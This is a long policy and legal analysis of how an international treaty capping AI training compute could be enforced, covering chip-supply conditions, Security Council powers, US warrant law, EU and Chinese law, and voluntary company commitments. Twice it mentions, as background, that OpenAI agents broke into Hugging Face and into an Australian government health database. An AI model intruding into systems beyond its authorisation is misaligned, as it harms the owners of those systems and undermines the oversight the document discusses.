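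Taiwan would also have the leverage that the United States had in the nuclear case, when Taiwan needed American fuel, because the rest of the world needs Taiwanese chips. Belfield counts Taiwan among the five governments whose active participation his Secure Chips Agreement requires, along with the United States, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. An arrangement with Taiwan like the IAEA's may therefore have to come first, since without it the other governments would be trying to control a supply they do not have.

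### Inspections as the price of supply

Belfield models his Secure Chips Agreement on Article III of the NPT, under which parties may not export nuclear material or specialised equipment to a state without nuclear weapons unless the IAEA can inspect how the buyer uses it. His parties would apply the same rule to large quantities of the most advanced AI chips, with the AI agency in the IAEA's place. He stresses that this would cover less than 1% of high-end chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips. A state that later came into compliance could buy again.

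Nuclear exporters had already gone further than the NPT requires. In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group decided that its members would normally sell reactors and fuel only to countries that accepted inspections of all their nuclear material. This put pressure on India, which had refused to join the NPT and had little uranium of its own. But India was also a very large potential customer, and in September 2008 the group agreed to exempt it. In return, India opened 14 of its 22 power reactors to inspectors and kept the other eight closed. A large buyer can evidently negotiate weaker conditions. China, which joined the group in 2004, later sold Pakistan more reactors despite the rule, saying that an earlier deal covered them.

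The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that had not joined. Parties had to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-parties within a year of the protocol's entry into force, and later had to stop exporting to them. They also restricted imports of products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A country outside the protocol therefore risked losing both suppliers and customers. South Korea, which had a growing chemical industry and exported many appliances and cars, joined in 1992. Every UN member is now a party. The trade limits were not the only reason, because from 1990 the richer parties also paid into a fund that met developing countries' costs.

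These schemes differ in what an outsider has to do to keep trading.

| Scheme | What suppliers withhold | What the buyer must accept | Can a state qualify without joining the treaty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear suppliers' rule of 1992 | Reactors, fuel and related equipment | Inspections of all its nuclear material | Yes |
| Montreal Protocol | Controlled chemicals | The protocol's limits and reporting | Yes, if the parties find that it complies |
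| Secure Chips Agreement (Belfield) | Large quantities of the most advanced AI chips | The agency's safeguards and chip tracking | No, it must take part in the agency |
| September 2025 draft | AI chips and chipmaking equipment | The whole treaty | Only if the agency makes an exception |

The Montreal rule is the fairest of the four because it let states outside the treaty keep trading if they stopped damaging the ozone layer. An AI treaty could likewise let a non-party keep trading if it kept its training runs below the cap and let inspectors confirm this. Such a state would have to accept inspection in writing, but would not have to accept the treaty's research bans or its difficult rules on leaving.

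Governments can also put conditions on companies. Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr, whose commentary PYMNTS summarised, suggest that middle powers such as India, Japan and Brazil make access to their combined markets conditional on pre-release testing and independent audits. These countries would not need agreement from the United States or China, because each government would be regulating sales on its own territory. The conditions would cover models that a company wants to sell there, but not models that a laboratory trains and keeps for itself.

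### A free choice or a forced one

Supporters of supply conditions argue that Merovia has no general right to another country's chips, so exporters that may refuse to sell at all may also offer to sell on terms. On this view, Merovia can turn the offer down and be no worse off than if nobody had made it, and nearly every treaty is a bargain of this sort. Belfield adds that the American export controls in force when he was writing cut China off from advanced chips, while his agreement would at least give it a way to qualify for them.

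The opposing argument is that the agreement leaves Merovia worse off than before, when it could buy chips from any willing seller. Under the agreement the sellers act together, and Merovia loses that option because it declined to join. A buyer with one supplier may technically be free to refuse its terms, but a government that expects its hospitals, companies and army to fall behind if it refuses would not feel very free. The states that set the terms might also escape them. Belfield accepts that critics could accuse his agreement, like the NPT, of dividing countries unfairly and overreaching, and he expects that importers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia could resent it. At the Security Council in September 2026, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, accused "certain major Powers" of seeking "digital hegemony" through technological monopoly, as dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For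 Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance* reported.

The seller's argument is strongest when the condition concerns the goods being sold. An exporter has an obvious interest in how a buyer uses its chips, so asking to inspect those chips is hard to call coercion. Asking to inspect every data centre in the country, including those that use chips made domestically, is a bigger demand. Cutting off repairs and software for chips that Merovia has already paid for, until it ratifies a whole treaty, would look more like a threat than an offer.

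Article 52 of the Vienna Convention voids only treaties procured by unlawful force. The developing countries that had wanted it to cover economic and political pressure agreed in 1969 not to press their amendment, and the conference adopted a separate declaration instead. The declaration "solemnly condemns" military, political or economic pressure that coerces a state into a treaty in violation of sovereign equality and freedom of consent. It does not void such a treaty or explain when hard bargaining becomes coercion, so Merovia could cite it in political argument but would be unlikely to win a case with it.

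A state that says it accepted a treaty under threat of force must support the claim with evidence. Iceland accepted the ICJ's jurisdiction over its fishing limits in a 1961 agreement with Britain. In 1972 it suggested to the court that it had done so while the Royal Navy was operating off its coast. The court agreed in 1973 that a treaty concluded under an unlawful threat of force is void, but said it could not act on a vague, unsupported accusation.

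The September draft would be evidence of a threat of force. If a state ratified because parties had announced that they might bomb its data centres, and if such strikes would break the Charter, Article 52 could make its ratification void. A possible reply is that the threat is directed only at states trying to build superintelligence, and that parties are subject to it as well. But the draft's assumption about unauthorised runs makes that group much wider than it sounds. A clause meant to hold the treaty together could therefore give a reluctant party its best legal argument for escaping it, whereas refusing to sell chips carries no such risk.

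### Binding every member at once

The Security Council can impose duties on Merovia without a new treaty, because Merovia gave broad advance consent when it joined the UN. Under Article 25 of the Charter, all 193 members have agreed to carry out the Council's decisions.

The Security Council must first find, under Article 39 of the UN Charter, that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It can then order measures short of force under Article 41, such as cutting economic relations, or authorise force under Article 42. A decision needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member. Under Article 103, it overrides conflicting obligations in other treaties. In 1992, Libya claimed a right under an aviation treaty to try two suspects in the Lockerbie bombing itself, but the Council had ordered it to hand them over, and the ICJ declined to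 protect the treaty right.

The wording matters. A resolution that "decides" normally binds, while one that "calls upon" states usually only urges them.

### Iraq, 1991

The Council's most intrusive inspections followed the Gulf War. Resolution 687 of 3 April 1991 required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres and its nuclear weapons programme, and gave it 15 days to declare them. A new UN Special Commission would inspect the chemical, biological and missile programmes at any location it chose, and the IAEA would handle the nuclear programme. Twelve members voted in favour, Cuba voted against, and Ecuador and Yemen abstained.

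The resolution made a formal ceasefire depend on Iraq's acceptance. Iraq accepted in writing on 6 April, but complained at length that the terms were unjust and said that it had no choice. Article 52 did not invalidate this acceptance, because the Council had authorised the war and the force was therefore lawful under the Charter.

The inspectors in Iraq had more legal power than any AI proposal would give its inspectors, and Iraq still obstructed them. In September 1991 Iraqi forces held an inspection team in a Baghdad car park for four days because it would not return documents about the nuclear programme. The UN Special Commission went on to destroy tens of thousands of chemical munitions. But Iraq did not admit that it had loaded biological agents into bombs and missile warheads until August 1995, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law had defected. The inspectors left in December 1998, just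 before American and British air strikes.

Iraq's defeat in war and a trade embargo kept the system going. The embargo was to last until the Council was satisfied, and it did great harm to ordinary Iraqis. Merovia, by contrast, has not invaded another country. The timetable would also be too slow for AI. Iraq had 15 days to prepare its declaration, and in that time Merovia's chips could perform about 2.6×10^25 operations, enough to finish its training run twice.

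### Duties for everyone

Resolution 687 dealt with one country after a war, but Resolution 1540, which the Council adopted unanimously on 28 April 2004, imposed duties on all states with no end date. Two months earlier, the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan had confessed to selling nuclear technology abroad. The Council found that the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons was a threat to the peace. It required every state to refrain from helping non-state actors acquire these weapons, to pass and enforce laws against this, and to control related materials and exports. A committee collects states' reports but has no inspectors. In 2022 the Council extended the committee's mandate to 2032.

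Several governments objected that the Council was making law. They argued that the Charter empowers it to deal with particular crises, and that general rules should come from treaties, which each state can refuse. India, which was not on the Council, warned that using the Council's powers this way could upset its balance with the General Assembly. Pakistan, which was on the Council, complained that the permanent members would be judging others while keeping their own nuclear weapons, but it voted for the resolution.

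The legal defence is fairly good. Article 39 refers to "any threat to the peace", without requiring that it come from a particular country, and a network that sells centrifuge parts through several countries is a general problem. Before the vote, the Council held an open debate in which dozens of non-members spoke. Nearly all states have since sent in reports, which makes it harder for them to argue that the duties never bound them. The political complaint remains that fifteen governments wrote a rule for more than 190.

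A compute resolution following this model would require states to register large chip clusters and criminalize unreported training runs. It would not need an agency, because each parliament would write its own law. It would also be weaker than it looked, because a government could pass the law and report having done so without ever enforcing it.

### Limits on the Council

The fullest judicial ruling on the limits of the Security Council's powers came in the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb. In 1993 the Council had created a criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which includes Articles 39 to 42. Tadić, the first defendant to stand trial there, argued that the Council had no power to create a court.

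The trial judges thought they could not review the Security Council's decision to create the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. In October 1995 the appeal judges disagreed and reviewed it. They held that the Council has wide discretion under Article 39 but is not above the law and must act within the UN's purposes and principles. What counts as a "threat to the peace" is largely a political judgement, but the war in Bosnia clearly qualified. Although Article 41 does not mention courts, the judges read its list of measures as examples and upheld the creation of the tribunal.

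By the same reasoning, the Council could create an inspectorate for data centres, or even one that licensed training runs, if it first identified a real threat. It is less clear how a state could challenge such a finding. Tadić could raise the point because he was on trial, but Merovia would have no court to go to unless the issue arose in another case.

### Could compute be a threat to the peace?

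The Council has determined that a non-military problem can threaten international peace and security, as it did in September 2014 about the extent of the Ebola outbreak in West Africa. But when Ireland and Niger proposed a resolution on the security effects of climate change in December 2021, Russia vetoed it and India voted against it. Members objected partly because the Council would be taking over a subject that had its own treaty.

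The Center on International Cooperation's *The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict* describes AI's implications for Article 39 as underdeveloped. France began to develop them at a Council meeting on 23 September 2026. According to the same centre's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), France argued that AI makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise more accessible and so falls within the Council's remit. This argument resembles the logic of resolution 1540, and it would more easily support a duty to keep dangerous models away from terrorists than a general limit on training.

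Compute is a step further removed from a threat. The same chips can model proteins or write advertisements, and a run of 10^25 FLOP may produce a harmless model. To treat the run as a threat, the Council would have to accept that large runs produce dangerous capabilities and that governments may discover them too late. Two incidents have made the second claim easier to believe. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health statistics database, and two months earlier OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. A court would probably defer to a finding based on such incidents, because the *Tadić* judges allowed the Council wide latitude. A resolution would be safer still if it named one run in one country and gave evidence of what the model could do.

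### What the Council has said

The Security Council has discussed AI but has so far not ordered any action on it. Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* dates the Council's first meeting on the subject to 2023. South Korea convened a high-level debate in September 2025. On 31 December 2025, four members (Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece) issued a joint statement on their own behalf rather than the Council's. It recalled the Council's responsibility for peace but took no position on how to govern AI. The Stimson Center, an American think tank, attributed the statement's careful language to divisions over whether the Council should have any role in AI governance.

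The Council's meeting in September 2026 was its first specifically about the safety of increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told members that the Council "faces an unprecedented threat" (The Indian Express, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*). The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked for safeguards (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). These statements were not a finding under Article 39, which only the Council can make, by a vote. At another debate on 24 November, Guterres called for a multilateral framework for managing AI risk with "credible and independent oversight" (Xinhua, 2026, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*).

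The permanent members disagree sharply on how to govern AI. France's foreign minister wanted governments to write common rules within the UN. Michael Kratsios, for the United States, rejected any "globalist scheme of control", dpa-AFX reported, and said the Council should share best practices. China called for closer cooperation. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report of the meeting, Russia's deputy ambassador said states should decide on controls nationally and that any dialogue must be intergovernmental and based on consensus.

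### The vetoes

The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on settling it peacefully, but not when it votes on enforcement under Chapter VII. The United States and China could therefore each veto an enforcement resolution about their own data centres. Either could also use its veto to protect an ally, so if Merovia were allied with the United States, a draft resolution on its training run might never reach a vote. The General Assembly could take the matter up instead, but it could only recommend measures.

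The Council therefore cannot impose a compute regime on the United States and China, where it would matter most, but it could help them impose one on everyone else. If Washington and Beijing agreed on limits, they could ask the Council to make the limits binding on all UN members, much as it endorsed the nuclear deal with Iran in 2015. They would need seven more votes and no veto from Russia, Britain or France, each of which could demand something in return. Trump has spoken of joint guardrails with Xi, so this is less far-fetched than Kratsios's speech suggests, although accepting a UN resolution would still be a large step for a government that rejects global governance.

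The complaints India and Pakistan made in 2004 would be stronger against a compute cap. Resolution 1540 mainly restricted smugglers and terrorists, whom no government defended, while a cap would restrict national industries in countries that had no vote on it, on terms drafted by the two governments with the largest such industries. The cap would be legally binding, but governments that had refused to sign a treaty might ignore it, just as North Korea has defied binding orders to give up its nuclear weapons since 2006.

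Drafters of such a resolution would have to decide whether to give it an end date. The embargo on Iraq had none, so any permanent member could prolong it by vetoing its removal. The panel of experts that monitored sanctions on North Korea needed renewal every year, and Russia ended it in March 2024 by vetoing the renewal. An AI inspectorate with an end date would likewise last only until a permanent member vetoed its renewal. If the inspectorate had no end date, the United States could veto a Chinese attempt to stop inspections that China had once supported, and China could do the same to the United States, so both would probably insist on an end date.

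## Domestic law and access to the data centre

A ratified treaty or a Security Council resolution could oblige the United States to admit inspectors, but neither would by itself oblige a company in Ohio to let them in. Treaties bind states, and private companies own most of the data centres where developers train large models. A government that has agreed to inspections must therefore use its own law to require owners to admit the inspectors. If it has no such law, it breaks its promise to the other parties, and under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties it cannot use its domestic law as an excuse.

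### Treaty or executive agreement

Under the US Constitution, the president needs the approval of two-thirds of the senators present to make a treaty, so 34 senators can always block one. The Senate can also attach conditions. It approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, with 28 conditions, one of which required a warrant if an owner refused an inspection. Two years later it voted down the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty.

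Presidents often avoid the two-thirds Senate vote by making an executive agreement, which binds the United States internationally as firmly as a treaty does. Some executive agreements are approved by a simple majority in both houses of Congress, as the 1972 agreement limiting American and Soviet missile launchers was. Others rest only on the president's own powers or on existing laws. Trump could use this second route for his guardrails with Xi, and could probably open the government's own data centres to Chinese visitors. He could not make a private company admit them unless a law passed by Congress allowed it. If the guardrails also limited the Pentagon's training runs, opponents would cite a 1961 law under which the president needs a treaty or an act of Congress to limit American armaments in a militarily significant way. It is unclear whether a training run counts as an armament.

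### The statute behind the treaty

A treaty is self-executing if American courts will enforce it without a further law from Congress. Arms control treaties usually are not self-executing. The Supreme Court applied this distinction in 2008 in the case of José Medellín, a Mexican citizen on death row in Texas. Police had never told him that he could contact his consulate, although a treaty required them to. The ICJ ruled in 2004 that the United States had to review his case, and President George W. Bush told the state courts to comply. The Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the ICJ's judgment bound the United States internationally but was not law that Texas courts had to apply, and that the president could not turn it into law on his own. Texas executed Medellín that August. An American court would probably treat an AI agency's order to stop a training run the same way unless Congress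 had passed a law to enforce such orders.

Congress can be slow to pass a law implementing a treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in April 1997, but Congress did not pass its implementing law until October 1998. President Clinton divided the work among federal departments in June 1999, and international inspectors first entered private American chemical plants in 2000. The November 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues gives parties 120 days to gather their large chip clusters into declared facilities. The United States could meet that deadline only if Congress passed the implementing law before the president ratified the agreement.

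The Fifth Amendment lets the government take private property for public use if it pays fair compensation, and Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States might use this power to centralise chips. At 2025 prices, buying out a company with 10,000 H100s would cost about $310 million. Stationing inspectors permanently at a site might also entitle its owner to compensation. In 2021 the Supreme Court held that California had taken property from fruit growers by giving union organisers a right to enter their farms. The Court exempted ordinary health and safety inspections, but that exemption might not cover a foreign team stationed beside the server hall for years.

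### When inspectors need a warrant

The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches of businesses as well as homes. In September 1975 an inspector from the federal workplace safety agency asked to look around an electrical and plumbing business in Pocatello, Idaho. Nobody had complained about the business, which had come up in the agency's selection process. The owner, Bill Barlow, asked for a warrant, but the inspector did not have one because the agency's statute did not require it.

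In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld, by five votes to three, a business owner's refusal to admit a federal workplace safety inspector without a warrant. The majority thought inspections without warrants gave officials in the field too much discretion over whom to search and when. But it made the warrants easy to get. The government can show that it chose the business under a general plan based on neutral criteria, such as the number of workers in an industry and how often inspectors should visit, without showing that the business has probably broken the law.

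An AI treaty could meet this standard with a published schedule. Selecting sites by their number of AI chips would be easier to defend before a judge than selecting them by power use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) reports that more than 80% of the electricity data centres use has nothing to do with AI, so selecting by power use would send inspectors mostly to sites without AI chips, including some that run the government's classified networks.

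Closely regulated industries are an exception, because their owners know on entering the business that officials will inspect them. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) lists only four that the Court had recognised in 45 years: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and car junkyards. Los Angeles wanted hotels added so that police could read guest registers on demand. The Court refused because hotels are not intrinsically dangerous and ordinary business rules do not amount to close regulation. It cited a brief from Google on how many other businesses such a broad exception would cover.

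Frontier AI is more plausibly dangerous than hotels, particularly after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but it lacks a history of supervision. An opinion article in Common Dreams points out that the United States has no licensing system for frontier AI and no legal authority to halt it, whereas private companies have needed a federal licence for nuclear power since 1954. Congress could create a similar system, and after some years the exception to the warrant requirement might apply. Until then, drafters should assume that inspectors will need a warrant whenever the owner refuses entry.

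### The chemical weapons statute

The 1998 statute, now in the U.S. Code, comes closest to a model for AI. The government must first ask for consent, which the owner may withhold "for any reason or no reason". If the owner refuses, the government can seek a warrant from a federal judge, normally without telling the owner. The type of warrant depends on the type of inspection.

| | Routine inspection | Challenge inspection |
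|---|---|---|
| Where | A plant that must report its chemicals | Any facility or location |
| When the owner hears | Within six hours of the international notice, if possible | Whenever the government thinks appropriate |
| Warrant if the owner refuses | Administrative | Criminal |
| What the judge needs | Proof that inspectors chose the site under the convention's procedures | Probable cause to believe that someone has broken the statute |

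For most types of plant, a judge can issue a warrant for a routine inspection only if the plant has not already had one that year. For the less dangerous chemicals, the country's total must also not exceed twenty routine inspections a year. A separate section makes it unlawful to refuse an inspection that the statute authorises. That section is compatible with the right to withhold consent only if refusal remains lawful until a judge issues a warrant.

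The president can refuse both routine and challenge inspections on national security grounds, a power the convention does not recognise. No president appears to have used it. If Congress included the same power in an AI statute, the other parties would have good reason to worry, because a frontier data centre is much easier to describe as a national security asset than a fertiliser plant.

Because companies feared for their secrets, Congress let them sue the United States, under another section of the U.S. Code, if an international inspector divulges their confidential information. A company must give a year's notice before suing, but once it has made a plausible case, the government has to disprove it. If the company wins, the government can try to recover the money abroad. An inspector whose wilful leak causes a loss that the United States has to pay for becomes ineligible for a US visa,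 as do the inspector's spouse and minor children.

The same remedy for AI would expose taxpayers to much larger claims, because one copied file of weights can hold most of the value of a company's investment in a model. Belfield would reduce the risk by having inspectors visit only the largest clusters and check a few racks at random for signs of tampering with remote monitoring equipment. A treaty's survival may also depend on such limits. In 2001 the United States rejected an inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention, partly because drug companies feared for their trade secrets.

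### One request, from notice to entry

Suppose Congress copies the 1998 statute for an AI treaty, replacing chemical plants with declared chip clusters. The treaty requires 48 hours' notice of a routine visit. The agency wants to check a declared training run at a data centre in Ohio with 10,000 H100s. A property company owns the building and an AI developer rents it.

At 9 a.m. on Monday the agency notifies the State Department, which handles such requests under the chemical weapons statute, and names the site and the inspectors. The president may object to an inspector who seems to threaten national security or the country's economic well-being, and no court can review the objection. But if the treaty follows the Chemical Weapons Convention, an objection made after this notice would be too late for this visit.

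By 3 p.m. the State Department should have given written notice to the property company and to the developer. Under the U.S. Code, the notice must include the type of inspection, how the agency chose the site, when the visit will begin and who is coming.

The property company agrees to the inspection, but the developer refuses. A landlord cannot normally consent to a search of rooms that a tenant controls, so on Tuesday morning lawyers from the Commerce Department apply to a federal magistrate judge for an administrative warrant. They swear that the treaty is in force, that the cluster is on the register, that the agency followed its selection procedure and that this is the site's only routine inspection of the year. They also list the records and areas that the inspectors want to see. If the application meets the legal requirements, the judge must issue the warrant promptly. The developer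 has no right to attend the proceeding, but it could ask a court afterwards to quash the warrant.

At 9 a.m. on Wednesday, the inspectors show their credentials at the door. An FBI special agent must accompany them. Staff from the environmental and workplace safety agencies are not allowed to, presumably so that companies don't have to worry about a weapons inspection turning up unrelated violations. If the developer still refuses entry, it is breaking the law.

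Once inside, inspectors may examine records, processes and controls that bear on compliance. But the statute excludes research, financial, pricing and personnel data "unless required by the Convention". Training logs could quite plausibly count as research data, so the treaty itself would have to name logs and code among the things inspectors may examine. Otherwise the developer could lawfully withhold the most useful evidence. For everything else, managed access would let the developer protect its secrets.

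The statute also prohibits sending samples abroad for analysis. Under the November draft, inspectors may not take data away from a facility either, but the party must, on request, give the technical body copies of the model saved during training. If that body had its offices in Geneva, an American company could not comply with both rules. Congress would have to drop the ban for model files, or the technical body would have to test them in the United States.

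The chips can keep running between the notice and the visit. At full speed, 10,000 H100s perform about 1.7×10^24 operations in 48 hours, so the developer could break a cap of 10^24 and delete the logs before the visit. In the hotel case, the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that an officer who reasonably suspects tampering may guard a register until a judge has ruled. To prevent deletion, an AI statute could similarly let federal agents seal the logs as soon as notice arrives.

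Suppose China asks for a challenge inspection of an undeclared warehouse in Nevada. If the owner refuses, the US government needs a criminal warrant and has to show the judge China's evidence or reasons for asking. An unexplained rise in electricity use may not be probable cause. If the judge refuses the warrant, the inspectors cannot enter. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows for this to some extent, requiring a challenged state to give the greatest degree of access it can, taking account of its constitutional rules on searches.

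Congress could make challenge inspections easier, because the criminal standard came from the Senate's 1997 conditions and the Supreme Court has not said that the Constitution requires it for such inspections. The monitoring network that Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose would apply one formula to every site, which looks similar to the neutral plan in Barlow's case. A judge might well accept an anomaly under that formula as grounds for an administrative warrant, provided that the inspection was not meant to secure a conviction.

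### Thresholds that the agency changes later

The agency might lower the cap while the dispute over the warrant continued. Whether the Ohio developer would have to obey the new cap depends largely on how American courts treat decisions that treaty parties make after ratification. The leading case is the D.C. Circuit's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), which concerned the American exemptions for methyl bromide.

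The Montreal Protocol's parties allowed the United States roughly 8,900 tonnes for 2005, of which up to 7,659 could be new production. The rest was to come from existing stocks, and each government was to take its stocks into account. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then permitted the full amount of new production. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued because the EPA had not followed the parties' conditions. Evidence before the court suggested that American stocks were already at least as large as the whole year's allowance.

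The judges held that the parties' decisions were not law that an American court could enforce. The protocol's clause on critical uses was an "agreement to agree", with the details left to later meetings. The judges imagined a treaty with Germany and France to save fuel. If diplomats later agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles per hour, the judges reasoned, nobody would think that American law had changed. A different ruling would have raised the question of whether Congress may hand lawmaking to an international body, which the judges preferred to avoid. The president could still make agreements that bound the executive's own conduct, but other countries would have to enforce the parties' decisions by negotiation.

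One of the three judges, Harry Edwards, agreed on narrower grounds. He stressed that the decisions filled gaps in the protocol rather than interpreting its words, and he left open how a court should treat a ruling from an international tribunal. Two years later, the Medellín judgment resolved much of that question against the tribunals.

Opinio Juris' *NRDC v. EPA* (2006) questioned the court's reasoning on delegation, and Cotter (2008) argued that the holding itself violated the separation of powers. These criticisms have some merit, since Congress had told the EPA to permit critical uses only as far as the protocol allowed. By ignoring the parties' conditions, the court left the EPA freer than Congress perhaps intended. But the ruling still stands, and drafters of an AI statute should plan around it.

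If the US statute bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and the Director-General lowers the treaty's cap to 10^23, an American company's run of 5×10^23 FLOP would put the United States in breach of the treaty without breaking American law.

Congress could write the statute to cover changes the agency makes later. It did this for the Montreal Protocol's adjustments, which are tighter limits that a majority can adopt for every party. The statute defines the protocol to include them, and the D.C. Circuit therefore treated them differently from the parties' decisions. Congress was more cautious about methyl bromide in 1998, when it tied the American phase-out to the protocol's schedule as of 21 October of that year and forbade the EPA to go faster. A statute that accepted any future cap from an international official would also invite the constitutional challenge that the court avoided.

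An American regulator could instead make each change by rule, which is legally safer but slow. The EPA took about nine months, from March to December 2004, to turn the parties' decision into a final rule. Under the MIRI drafts, an emergency cut lasts only 30 days without the council's approval. American agencies can skip public comment in a real emergency, but companies often challenge them when they do.

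The most workable statute would combine the two approaches. Congress could set a range, for example from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP, and require the regulator to match the agency's cap within a few days, as long as the cap stayed within that range. Congress would then have chosen the limits itself. Under the November draft, the United States could also veto any lasting change, which would make it harder to argue that foreigners had written American law.

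The two signatures in that draft would be harder to accommodate. A Chinese inspector who could stop a run in Texas would be exercising real power under American law, and the Constitution requires the president, the courts or department heads to appoint officials who do that. John Yoo, an American law professor, raised this objection to the chemical weapons inspectors in 1998, although those inspectors only gather facts. Congress could try to avoid the problem by having an American official issue the permit and treating the Chinese signature as a condition for it, but a court might reject that as an evasion of the requirement.

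### The European Union

In Europe, the first difficulty is determining who may sign the treaty. The EU's Court of Justice held in 1971 that once the European Community had adopted common rules on a subject, its member states could no longer make treaties that affected those rules. The AI Act sets such rules, which is why the EU signed the Council of Europe's AI convention in its own name.

However, the AI Act does not cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and the EU's treaties leave national security to each member state. The EU could not accept a compute treaty covering a French military data centre alone, so France and the other members would have to join alongside it. Mixed agreements like this can take a long time to get through every national parliament. The EU and Canada signed a trade agreement in 2016, and some member states had still not ratified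 it in 2025.

An international agency could share inspections with a regional body, as the IAEA does with Euratom, the European nuclear body. In 1973 the IAEA made a safeguards agreement with Euratom and those of its members that had no nuclear weapons. Euratom inspects the plants, and the IAEA checks the results and makes its own visits. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises large models, could take Euratom's role, but the AI Act gives it access to documents, models and source code, with no routine right to enter data centres.

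The Court of Justice's 1958 Meroni judgment limits how much discretion the EU may hand over. The High Authority, the executive of the European Coal and Steel Community, had let two Brussels bodies run a fund that evened out the price of imported scrap. Meroni, an Italian steelmaker, refused to pay what they charged, and the Court annulled the demand. It reasoned that the High Authority could delegate clearly defined executive tasks, which a court could check against set criteria, but not a wide discretion that amounted to making policy.

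In Opinion 1/76, the Court of Justice considered a planned fund that would have paid owners to take barges off the Rhine, with Switzerland as a member. The Court accepted that the Community could help create an international body with decision-making powers. It did not have to decide whether the Meroni limit applied to such a body, because the draft defined the fund's powers so precisely that they were only executive. The Court rejected the draft for other reasons, including how it sidelined the Community's institutions and set up a tribunal.

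The Court relaxed the limit a little in 2014, when Britain challenged the power of the EU's financial markets authority to ban short selling, which is betting that a share price will fall. The judges upheld the power because the authority could use it only temporarily, and only against cross-border threats to financial stability that national regulators had failed to deal with.

An AI agency that refused training runs above a fixed number of FLOP would easily fit these rulings. An agency that could refuse any run posing an "unacceptable risk" would be vulnerable to challenge under them, unless the treaty listed the evidence it had to consider and let companies contest its decisions in court. The Meroni limit grew out of delegation within Europe, so it is uncertain whether it applies to a worldwide treaty body, but a careful drafter would respect it anyway.

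The agency's later decisions could take domestic effect more easily under European law than under American law. In 1990 the Court of Justice held that decisions of a council set up under the Community's agreement with Turkey were part of Community law, and that a Turkish worker could rely on them in a Dutch court if they were clear and unconditional. A lower compute cap might therefore take effect in Europe without a new statute, if the EU had joined the treaty and the cap was precise enough.

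EU competition law offers a model for access to buildings. European Commission officials may inspect a company suspected of fixing prices, and if it resists, the member state must help them, with a warrant where national law requires one. The national judge can check that the search is not arbitrary or excessive but cannot question whether it is necessary. The EU could pass a similar law for AI inspectors, probably with Commission officials leading the visit.

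### China

The Standing Committee of China's legislature approves important treaties, as it did with the World AI Cooperation Organization in November. The constitution does not settle whether a treaty then applies directly, and in practice the government writes regulations to carry it out. The government adopted rules on controlled chemicals in 1995, two years before China ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention.

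Chinese officials do not generally need a judge's warrant to inspect a business, so restrictions on sharing data would usually hinder an international agency more than a company's refusal. Article 36 of the Data Security Law of 2021 bars anyone in China from giving data stored there to a foreign judicial or law enforcement body without official approval. It is unclear whether an international agency would count as such a body, but a cautious company would ask officials first. Since 2022 companies have also needed a security assessment before sending "important data" abroad, and it is unclear whether training logs or weights would count. The legislature widened the counter-espionage law in 2023 and the state secrets law in 2024, and these laws might make an engineer nervous about explaining a log to a foreign visitor.

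China could still agree to inspections. Article 36 refers to treaties, so the authorities could approve access under one, and the legislature could exempt inspectors' work from the other rules. An AI treaty should require each party to adopt such exemptions before the treaty takes effect. Otherwise, a ministry in Beijing could block a visit by withholding one approval.

The best recent test of China's willingness to admit foreign inspectors concerned company audits. Under a US law of 2020, Chinese companies faced removal from American stock exchanges if the American audit regulator could not inspect their auditors. China had refused such inspections for over a decade, citing sovereignty and secrecy. The two sides reached an agreement in August 2022, and more than 30 American inspectors and other staff spent nine weeks that autumn reviewing audit files in Hong Kong. In December the regulator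 announced that it had obtained complete access for the first time. So China will let foreign inspectors see sensitive records if refusing would do it enough harm. But it kept them off the mainland, and a data centre on the mainland would have to be inspected there.

### What companies have agreed to

A company could invite inspectors in, which in the United States would make a warrant unnecessary. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US government's AI Safety Institute test their major new models before and after release, and Britain's institute has made similar arrangements. The testers examine models, usually from their own offices, and have no right to count chips or read training logs. A company can also end the arrangement.

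The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities goes further in some respects. Trump signed it at the White House on 29 September 2026 with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. According to The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*, each company promises four layers of control. The company will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep them from hacking into other systems. A separate internal team will check that the monitoring works, an independent outside auditor will assess it, and a committee of independent directors will receive the reports.

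Nobody outside a company has a right to see those reports. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* notes that each company picks its own auditor, who needs no government licence. Cato, which generally opposes regulation, likes this flexibility but criticizes the document for leaving the government's role undefined. Trump called the accord morally binding, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements.

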